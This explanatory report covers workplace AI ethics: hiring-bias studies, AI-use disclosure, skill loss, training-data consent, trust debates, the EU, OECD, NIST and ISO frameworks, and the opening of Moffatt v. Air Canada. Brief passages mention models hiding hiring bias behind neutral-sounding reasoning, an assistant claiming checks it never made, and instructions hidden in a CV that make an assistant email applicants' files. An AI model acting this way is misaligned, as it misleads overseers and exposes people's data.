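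The largest recent test of this kind is by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, who had 14 models judge 24,024 pairs each. The applications were for real entry-level jobs in the United States, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. Only the pairs with two different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the applicant with a distinctively White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443:

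**gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points**

Human recruiters at large US companies showed a gap of 1.6 points in the field experiment that Gao and colleagues replicated. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap between Black and White names. Most of the 13 also favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made a hiring task more realistic by adding a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had looked fair in simpler tests then favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Instructions not to discriminate did not prevent this. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so a manager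 reading it would not have noticed the bias.

Removing applicants' names reduces gender bias more effectively than telling a model to ignore gender. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, telling the models to disregard gender failed with all five, while removing names eliminated nearly all of the preference for women. However, Karvonen and Marks found that models could also infer race from an applicant's link to a historically Black college, so removing names may not be enough.

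Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal activity. They compared this activity on texts about different groups, found the pattern that tracked race or gender, and set that pattern to a neutral midpoint for every applicant. The gaps between groups fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. An employer that rents a model over the internet can't do this, because it has no access to the model's internals.

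There is a good case that bias in AI résumé screening is now small. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste. Human recruiters also discriminate, so employers should compare a model with them rather than with a perfect judge. However, a popular model can repeat the same bias at thousands of employers, not just at one as a biased recruiter would.

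Having a person make the final choice may not correct an AI's hiring bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with or without advice from a simulated AI. Participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the advice favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

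### Disclosure

A client may be paying for a person's judgement, and a reader may want to check AI-written text more closely. Someone who hides an AI assistant's part in the work keeps the client from deciding whether to accept it and the reader from deciding how closely to check it, even if every sentence is correct.

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people who admitted using AI were consistently trusted less (Schilke and Reimann, 2025, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading, and clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to lost legitimacy, because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking. In *The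 transparency dilemma*, they report that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

These results create an incentive to conceal. For someone who cares only about being trusted, silence is the better choice whenever

**chance of exposure × trust lost if exposed < trust lost by disclosing**

Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers trust in a worker by 15 points and being exposed lowers it by 30. A worker then keeps more trust on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure is above one in two. For an ordinary email or memo the chance is close to zero, so the penalty falls almost entirely on honest colleagues. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 61% of workers had avoided revealing their use of AI. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) "would probably be ashamed to admit using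 the tools".

People who admit to using a language model a little may still be punished for it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave up some of their own money to punish peers who had used language models. They punished peers who reported low use more harshly than peers whose low use they could observe, presumably because they did not believe the reports.

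The penalty for using AI may fade as AI use becomes normal. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly labelled the code's author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence, but the "junior" label lowered them. Nearly all the engineers (98%) generated code with AI themselves. Butler and colleagues also cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

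Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Some reviewers may also have overlooked the label, since only 28 of the 238 reviews that Butler and colleagues checked of code labelled as AI-assisted mentioned AI. The engineers rated competence, which is not quite the same as trust. The study is good evidence about experienced AI users, but weaker evidence about a client who hires a law firm.

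Readers who trust unchecked text too much should trust it less, so a fall in trust is not always a harm. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often, but only the detailed one reduced trust. Disclosure can also end suspicion. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study in which readers of research abstracts speculated about who had written them until a disclosure settled the question.

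A one-line disclosure of AI use, with details on request, seems a sensible default for text that people will act on. There is much less reason to disclose help with spelling. Requiring everyone to disclose would at least spread the penalty for disclosure evenly, though an employer would need some way to detect people who didn't comply.

### Skill and effort

Staff learn many skills by doing routine work, and an AI assistant that does this work well deprives them of practice. The loss matters most for the skill of judging drafts, because employers rely on that skill to catch the assistant's mistakes.

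The best measurement of how AI assistance affects learning comes from Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. They worked on tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. The research came from Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had no commercial reason to want this result. The experiment covered a single session, so it cannot show a lasting loss of skill. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, but they chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

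In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied skills that doctors already had by comparing colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The software was an image detector, not a generative assistant. Public funders in Europe and Japan paid for the study.

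Evidence on poor work passed to colleagues comes mainly from opinion surveys. The best known, published in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025, introduced the term "workslop" for AI-made work that looks finished but lacks substance. Of 1,150 US employees, 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they estimated each case took nearly two hours to deal with. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, ran the survey with a Stanford laboratory. The employees had to guess both the time lost and whether AI had produced the work.

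The ethical complaint about workslop, or careless AI-generated work, is that the sender saves time by making more work for someone else. If a careless draft saves its author an hour but adds two hours to a colleague's work, the firm loses an hour while the author appears more productive. However, people sent each other bad work long before 2022, and the survey includes no comparison with bad work that people wrote themselves. Also, not every lost skill is worth keeping. Few office workers still need to do long division by hand, for example.

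### Consent and credit for training data

Developers trained generative AI models on vast numbers of books, articles, pictures and programs, mostly without asking the people who made them. An assistant's summary of tax law might be free of errors partly because the model was trained on a textbook whose author received neither payment nor credit. Some assistants now compete with the people whose work they were trained on.

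In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) presented 960 people in the United States with scenarios based on reported AI failures. Participants widely recognised failures that they could see in the output, such as hallucinations, but were often unaware of problems in how developers collect and use data. The survey measured awareness, so it does not show how many people would object if they knew about these problems.

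An employer that cares what data a model was trained on will struggle to find out. Stanford HAI reproduces an openness index in which only two of the 14 models shown scored any points for disclosing their main training data. On a broader index of developer transparency, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Developers argue that a model learns from text much as a person does, and nobody needs an author's permission to learn from a book. A US federal judge largely accepted this in June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The ruling doesn't settle whether such training is fair to authors, because a model, unlike a person who learns from a textbook, can answer questions for millions of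 the author's potential readers.

Licences can provide for authors' consent and payment, but crediting authors is harder. An answer may draw on patterns from thousands of texts, and a sentence usually cannot be traced to any one of them. Retrieval makes credit easier because the assistant can link to the documents it used. Some developers offer copyright indemnities, but these protect customers and do not compensate authors.

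*Dream machine* (2026) describes studios that sue AI companies for scraping their work while their own staff paste unreleased material into the same companies' chatbots, but it does not name any of them.

### When responsible-AI aims conflict

Stanford HAI summarises several studies in which progress on one aim of responsible AI harmed another. The clearest conflict is between privacy and fairness. *Differential privacy* protects people in a training set by adding random noise, which makes it hard to work out whether a particular person's data was included. Suppose a hospital adds noise of about 10 to a count of patients with some symptom. The noise equals 1% of a group of 1,000 patients, but 20% of a group of 50. The same amount of noise therefore hides much more of what the model could have learned about the smaller group.

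Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied a model that hospitals trained jointly to detect Alzheimer's disease. Stronger privacy protection cut its accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. Two methods based on encryption kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) found that differential privacy also reduced fairness in models that analyse faces and lowered their accuracy by up to 33 points.

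The evidence that safety reduces accuracy is weaker. Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 language models and found that GPT-4 was the most accurate, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B best avoided toxic output. These two models come from different developers, so the comparison does not show that making a model safer would make it less accurate.

None of these studies tested a current workplace assistant. Some conflicts are also mild. For example, the method Karvonen and Marks used to remove bias lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for others.

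Workplaces also face conflicts unrelated to how a model is trained. At a hypothetical accounting firm, 500 employees each send an approved assistant 20 prompts a day, or about 200,000 a month. The firm reasonably wants to log every prompt and answer to investigate mistakes. In the Pinsent Masons case, the transcript revealed the assistant's warning. Gaps in a log can also hide misuse. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a fault that let Copilot users, potentially including malicious insiders, access files without leaving an audit record.

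But the log would also contain things that staff would never tell a manager, such as questions about how to word a request for sick leave or whether a partner's instruction is legal. If employees know that managers can read their prompts, some will switch to personal accounts. If they moved even a tenth of their prompts, 20,000 a month would be missing from the log, and any client data in them would go to an outside tool. Strict monitoring would then reduce accountability and confidentiality as well as privacy.

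| Design | Can the firm investigate an error? | Effect on staff privacy |
|---|---|---|
| No log | Only if the employee kept a copy | None |
| Full log, open to managers | Yes, unless staff used a personal account | Severe |
| Log of client work only | Yes, if staff used the right workspace | Small |
| Full log, sealed until an incident | Yes, once someone reports a problem | Moderate, since the log could still leak |

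The sealed log is probably the best choice for this firm. Two people outside the employee's chain of command would have to agree to open an entry, the system would record each opening, and the firm would explain the rules to staff in advance. The firm would lose the chance to spot bad habits before they cause harm, though software could scan prompts for client account numbers without anyone reading them. The firm would also have to decide when to delete entries. Deleting them after a year would protect staff from having old remarks held against them, but would leave no record if a client complained after two years.

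## What trustworthy and responsible AI mean and what the frameworks ask

Governments, standards bodies and companies have published many frameworks for AI since 2019, and most describe their aim as *trustworthy AI* or *responsible AI*. Some philosophers object to the term *trustworthy AI* because they think people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. The frameworks range from voluntary advice to the European Union's AI Act, a law whose strictest duties legislators postponed in July 2026.

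### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust* is an attitude, while *reliance* means acting as if something will work. *Trustworthiness* is the quality of deserving trust or reliance, which a person or thing can have even if no one trusts or relies on it.

People can rely on AI without trusting it, as when a manager who distrusts an AI assistant forwards its summary unread because a meeting starts in two minutes. This may partly explain why more people use AI than trust it. Trust and mistrust can also be mistaken, and Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, takes two terms for this from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. An employee who believes an assistant that invents figures has *misplaced trust*, and a colleague who refuses one that would have done the job well has *misplaced mistrust*. A campaign to raise staff trust in AI is therefore worth running only if the tool deserves more trust than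 it gets.

### The argument that nobody can trust an AI system

Ryan was responding to an expert group appointed by the European Commission, which in 2019 asked for trust in AI technology itself as well as in the organisations behind it. He has no objection to trusting the organisations. His case against trusting the technology runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust someone to do something is to expect more than that they will probably do it. The person who trusts also expects them to act out of goodwill or because of a commitment.
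2. Someone who breaks that trust betrays the person who gave it. A thing that people merely rely on can only disappoint them.
3. To betray anyone, a party must be able to care about others, or to take on a commitment and answer for breaking it.
4. AI systems can do neither.
5. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them, and something that nobody can trust cannot be trustworthy.
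6. Calling AI trustworthy treats the system as responsible for its failures, which lets the people who build and use it avoid responsibility.

For the first two steps, Ryan uses an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it. If he stopped, they would be disappointed but hardly betrayed, because they never trusted him. Some philosophers hold a "rational" account of trust as just a well-founded prediction, which implies that the women do trust him. Ryan takes this as a reason to call it an account of reliance instead.

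The fourth step is partly out of date. Ryan wrote about narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and argued that it feels nothing about the people who depend on it. Today's assistants do many kinds of work and can write "I will check every figure", which reads like a commitment. A user who learns that no check took place may well feel betrayed. But the assistant still cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so Ryan's point that AI cannot answer for a broken commitment still holds, even if his point about feelings is now harder to settle.

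The sixth step is the weakest because it is a prediction about how people react to a word, and Ryan gives no evidence that companies escape blame more often when their AI is called trustworthy. The guidelines he criticises also list accountability as a requirement.

### Replies to Ryan

*Trustworthy AI*, a response to critics of a rival theory, appeals to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck, so a theory on which nobody can trust a car has to explain why so many competent speakers are wrong. This is a fair objection to a claim about the word "trust", but people also say they trust a rope without concluding that it has any obligation to them.

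*Beyond the algorithm* summarises a more substantial reply from Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations and derive an artefact's obligations from its functions. Its *design function* is what its designer meant it to do, and its *etiological function* is the one it has acquired through a history of performing it successfully. A transcription program ought to record speech accurately, so it is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to do so, even without goodwill. Trustworthiness in this sense requires more than predictability, since a program that drops every third sentence is predictable but does not fulfil its function.

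The theory suits a transcription program better than a general assistant, whose function is to help with almost anything staff type. An employer who wanted to apply the theory to an assistant would first have to say what the assistant is for. The theory also uses "ought" in a weak sense that doesn't involve blame. A heart ought to pump blood, but nobody blames a heart that fails, so obligations of this kind cannot replace a person who answers for the result.

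*Trust in Medical AI*, which concerns diabetes apps, instead distinguishes trust between humans from trust between humans and AI. Both involve reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability to risk, but their ethical dimensions differ. On this view, Ryan has shown only that AI cannot receive the kind of trust people give one another.

The simplest reply is that calling AI trustworthy is shorthand for saying that the organisation behind it is trustworthy. Ryan largely accepts this. In one of his examples, eBay's users rely on its algorithms to show related products but trust the company to deal with fraud. If a firm that advertises trustworthy AI means that it has checked the system for a stated job and will answer for the results, Ryan would object only to the wording, preferring "reliable AI".

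There is a practical case for his preference. *Before and beyond trust* discusses care.data, an abandoned plan to collect patient records from family doctors in England, and argues that asking people for trust can backfire when they doubt they have good reason to give it. A hospital can publish error rates and a complaints procedure without asking patients to trust its software.

Whichever side of the dispute an employer takes, it needs evidence that the assistant does its stated job and a person who answers for it when it doesn't. If "trustworthy" means only that a system deserves to be relied on, Ryan could accept the idea under another name.

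### Trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI ethics and AI safety

*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* observes that people use "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible" interchangeably, often without making clear what they mean. The terms are more useful when they answer different questions. Take an assistant that reads job applications and proposes whom to interview:

- *AI ethics* is the study of what people ought to do with AI. It asks whether software should rank applicants at all.
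- *Trustworthy AI* describes a system. The question is whether this one treats equally qualified applicants equally and keeps their data secure.
- *Responsible AI* describes an organisation's conduct, such as who approved the tool and who replies to a rejected applicant who complains.
- *AI safety* is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Here it might ask whether instructions hidden in a CV could make the assistant email other applicants' files to a stranger.

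Whether an AI system is trustworthy is a separate question from whether the firm using it is responsible. A careless firm can buy a trustworthy system by luck, and a responsible firm can test its system, find that it is not trustworthy and switch it off.

### The EU guidelines and the OECD principles

The expert group's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) says trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and sets seven requirements. The examples below apply these requirements to an office assistant.

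| Requirement | What it asks for | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Informed decisions by people, who can step in | Staff can edit or reject a draft |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, security and a fallback plan | Work continues if the assistant fails |
| Privacy and data governance | Good-quality data and legitimate access to it | The assistant opens only files the user needs |
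| Transparency | Traceable, explained decisions and honesty about the use of AI | Customers know when a chatbot is replying |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, and access for all | The assistant works with a screen reader |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefits for everyone, including future generations | The firm considers the energy used |
| Accountability | Audits and redress | A customer harmed by an error can complain to a person |

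In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist for developers and deployers, after a pilot in which organisations commented on a draft. A firm fills in the checklist itself and does not have to show its answers to anyone outside. The requirements also set no thresholds. They include accuracy, for example, but each firm decides whether an error in one summary out of fifty is acceptable.

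The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles that cover similar topics: inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. It calls on governments and "AI actors", which include any organisation that deploys AI, to promote them. Under the accountability principle, organisations should manage risk at every phase of a system's life and keep records that allow someone to analyse an output later.

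The OECD revised its AI principles in 2024 in response to generative AI. It added risks from using a system outside its intended purpose, which is common with general assistants, and asked for ways to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves. According to *Evolving with innovation* (2024), 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, have endorsed the principles. As an OECD recommendation, they are a political commitment with no legal force.

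### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, published a voluntary framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI. *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. *Govern* sets policies and responsibilities, *map* describes the system's uses and who could be affected, *measure* tests and tracks the risks, and *manage* decides what to do about them. The functions break down into 72 more detailed outcomes. NIST says these are not a checklist or necessarily an ordered set of steps.

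In July 2024, NIST added a generative AI profile to its AI Risk Management Framework. The profile lists 12 risks, including data privacy, harmful bias and "confabulation", its word for hallucination, and suggests about 200 actions to manage them. Many of these actions suit developers with access to the model better than organizations that pay to use someone else's.

NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) for political as well as technical reasons. According to a notice now attached to the framework, the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them would not repeal any law against discrimination, but a company that promises to follow NIST should specify which version it means.

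Voluntary guidance can carry some legal weight. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile or a similar recognised framework.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is the only one of these voluntary instruments that organisations can be certified against. It sets requirements for an AI *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess risks, decide how to handle them, consider how its AI affects people, audit itself and fix the problems it finds.

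Much of this overlaps with NIST's framework. NIST compared its framework with the standard's final draft and matched the framework's outcome on ongoing monitoring and periodic review to the standard's clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. The main difference is that an outside auditor can certify that a management system meets the standard.

The certificate covers the organisation's processes, within a scope the organisation defines, and does not measure how accurate its assistant is. In principle, a firm whose assistant makes serious errors in 5% of summaries could hold one if it had assessed that risk and followed its own rules for accepting it. A developer's certificate also does not cover how a customer uses the product. A buyer should therefore ask what the certificate covers and request test results separately.

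### The EU AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices and places heavy duties on *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or serves as a safety component in certain products. It sets lighter transparency duties for chatbots and generated content, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers developers who sell into the EU, wherever they are based.

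The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban on AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
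| Transparency | August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up the bodies to assess AI systems. Duties that already applied remain in force, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) stresses.

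Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU only gave itself more time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, and a later start date does not reduce them. The delay also means that a job applicant screened by software waits 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The wait may be longer still, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Developers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

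Drafting emails and summarising documents are not normally high-risk uses, but ranking job applicants is, even if an employee does it with the same general assistant. Employers who deploy a high-risk system will have to follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell their workers about it. An employer that turns a general assistant into a high-risk system can also take on the developer's duties. The amended Act then requires the original developer to help, unless the developer has clearly specified that customers must not change its product in this way.

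Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For large companies, the limit is whichever amount is higher.

| Instrument | Addressed to | Status | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2019) | Developers and deployers | Voluntary | None, only a self-assessment |
| OECD principles | Governments and organisations active in AI | Political commitment | None for companies |
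| NIST framework and 2024 profile | Any organisation | Voluntary | No official certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Certification by an auditor |
| EU AI Act | Developers, deployers and others in the supply chain | Law | Regulators, plus assessment of high-risk systems before sale |

### What remains of the AI literacy duty

The Act's most widely applicable duty concerns staff training. According to the think tank interface, Article 4 required developers and deployers, from February 2025, to do their best to give everyone who used AI on their behalf a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage literacy. The final amendment kept a weaker duty on firms, which must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee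 that any individual reaches a particular level.

The change affects what a regulator can ask, but a company that does nothing still breaks the law. Suppose a company shows all its staff a ten-minute video about chatbots. Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether staff had learned enough, whereas now it can ask whether the video was a suitable measure given what staff already knew and what they use AI for. The video might be enough for people who only use AI to correct their grammar, but would be hard to defend for those who use it to decide insurance claims.

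The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applies to organisations of any size and sector, and extends to contractors. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that Article 4 does not require standardised courses, outside certification or an AI officer. It advises firms to record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part. The regulator warns that poor AI literacy that leads to harm could count as a breach of the firm's duty of care.

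National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* (2025) gave 3 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Act's main list of fines omits Article 4, so the penalty for most firms depends on national law. But the amendment lets the EU's AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those missing from the list, which seems to include the literacy requirement in Article 4.

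Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) notes that Article 26 separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to ensure that the staff who handle them have enough training. This more demanding duty was postponed along with the other high-risk rules, so for uses such as hiring it begins in December 2027.

### NIST's four functions applied to 5,000 staff

Suppose an insurance company gives all 5,000 of its staff an AI assistant that summarises documents and email threads and drafts letters to customers. The company decides to follow NIST's framework.

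Most organisations start with *Govern*. Several of its outcomes are easy to check, including whether the assistant appears in an inventory of AI systems, whether a named executive is responsible for it, and whether staff have had training. Under the framework, the company should also match its effort to its *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. NIST does not prescribe that amount, so an insurer that accepts ten wrong letters a day and one that accepts none could both follow the framework.

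For *map*, the company lists the assistant's intended uses and known limits, the people affected, and the arrangements for human review. An auditor can confirm that the list exists, but nobody can confirm that it is complete, because staff will find uses the company never considered. The company also has to decide which uses to forbid, and ranking job applicants would be a sensible first one to rule out.

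The mapping also includes an estimate of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. One simple way to combine them is to multiply, which gives an expected cost:

| Use | Outputs a day | Serious errors left after review | Cost per error | Expected cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
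| Internal summaries | 19,000 | 3% | €10 | €5,700 |
| Letters to customers | 1,000 | 1% | €1,000 | €10,000 |

The letters carry more risk than the summaries, even though there are far fewer of them and their error rate is lower. Ranking by error count alone would have put the summaries first, because they produce 570 errors a day and the letters produce ten.

*Measure* is the part of the framework closest to a test, because it calls for evidence from conditions similar to those of actual use. The 3% in the table could come from a pilot in which specialists compared 400 summaries with their sources and found serious errors in 12. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 320 to 990 wrong summaries a day. A larger sample would narrow the range, but NIST does not define a serious error, and a stricter definition could double the rate even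 if the assistant did not change. The company must also document the risks that it cannot measure, such as a gradual loss of skill among its claims handlers.

Under *manage*, the company can reduce a risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. It can test some of its preparations, for instance by switching off the assistant for an hour to see whether work continues, or by filing a false error report and timing the response. It should also repeat its accuracy test when the developer replaces the model.

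Deciding whether to add a safeguard is less mechanical. Having a second person read every customer letter, at six minutes each, would take 100 hours a day and cost €4,000 at €40 an hour. If second readers caught 70% of the errors, they would prevent €7,000 of expected losses, more than the check costs. But if a wrong letter cost €500 instead of €1,000, they would prevent only €3,500, and the company would lose money. The check breaks even at about €570 per error. The decision therefore depends on the company's estimate of the harm to a customer, which is partly a moral judgement because a wrongly refused claim may cost the insurer very little and the customer a great deal.

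| Function | What the company can check | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Inventory, named executive, training records | How much risk to accept |
| Map | A written list of uses, limits and people affected | Which uses to forbid, and how bad each harm is |
| Measure | Error rate in a sample from actual work | Which errors count as serious |
| Manage | Shutdown drill, response to error reports | Whether to proceed, and which safeguards are worth the cost |

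NIST could not reasonably fill in the last column itself, because a newsletter publisher and a hospital should not have the same tolerance for error. But this flexibility means that readers learn little from a company's statement that it follows the NIST framework unless the company also publishes its thresholds and results.

### Ethics washing and principles without enforcement

Critics use the term *ethics washing* for ethical commitments that serve to improve a company's image or prevent binding rules. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had sat on the EU expert group, made this charge against its guidelines in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. His task in the group had been to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He reported that industry representatives and their allies had the phrase "red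 lines" removed, and that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. Like Ryan, he held that only humans can be trustworthy, and he dismissed trustworthy AI as a marketing story. He still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

Later events partly weaken Metzinger's criticism. The AI Act bans social scoring by companies as well as governments, its preamble draws on the group's seven requirements, and its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Voluntary principles evidently did not prevent legislation in Europe, and some of their language ended up in the law. But the Act excludes military systems, so it does not include Metzinger's red line on weapons. Industry may also have influenced the guidelines even though a law eventually passed. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti has warned of the opposite mistake, "ethics bashing", in which critics dismiss all moral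 reasoning about technology because companies have misused some of it.

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argues that AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but that medicine has four things AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe duties to the patient. They also have a long professional history of norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold them to account. Without these, Mittelstadt argues, agreement on principles can hide disagreement about what to do, even among sincere companies. For example, two employers can both endorse fairness while one removes names from job applications and the other needs to know applicants' race or sex to compare interview rates between groups.

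One reply to Mittelstadt is that many people who use AI assistants already belong to the kind of profession he describes. Courts have punished lawyers for fabricated citations under duties that existed long before ChatGPT. This supports his view that accountability matters more than the wording of principles, and his criticism still applies to developers and to office staff who have no professional regulator.

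Newer instruments fill some of the gaps. NIST's framework offers a method for turning principles into practice, ISO/IEC 42001 brings in an outside auditor, and the AI Act adds penalties. However, a company can still adopt a formal policy that leaves daily work largely unchanged, which researchers call *decoupling*, and an auditor who mostly examines documents may not notice. Mittelstadt proposed going further by licensing developers of high-risk AI, much as states license doctors. The AI Act regulates systems and the organisations behind them but does not license individual developers.

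Published principles can also have unintended legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public statement about how a company tests its AI may count as deception. This gives firms a reason to do what they promise, but also to word their promises vaguely.

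## Who is responsible when an assistant is wrong

When an AI assistant's mistake harms someone, "who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, who has to explain it, or who has to pay for it. These may be different people. If a waiter trips on a loose floorboard and spills soup on a guest, the waiter caused the stain, but the manager who ignored the floorboard deserves the blame. The guest will expect an explanation from whoever is in charge that evening, and the restaurant's owner pays for the dry cleaning.

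Philosophers writing about AI have argued mostly about blame, while courts have dealt mostly with who must pay. The courts' best-known decision on a chatbot concerned a few hundred dollars.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. This was wrong. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow claims after travel.

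Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee estimated the discounted fare at about C$380 each way. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the problem had been noted so that the chatbot could be updated. The airline still did not pay the refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal without a lawyer.

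In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated Moffatt's claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

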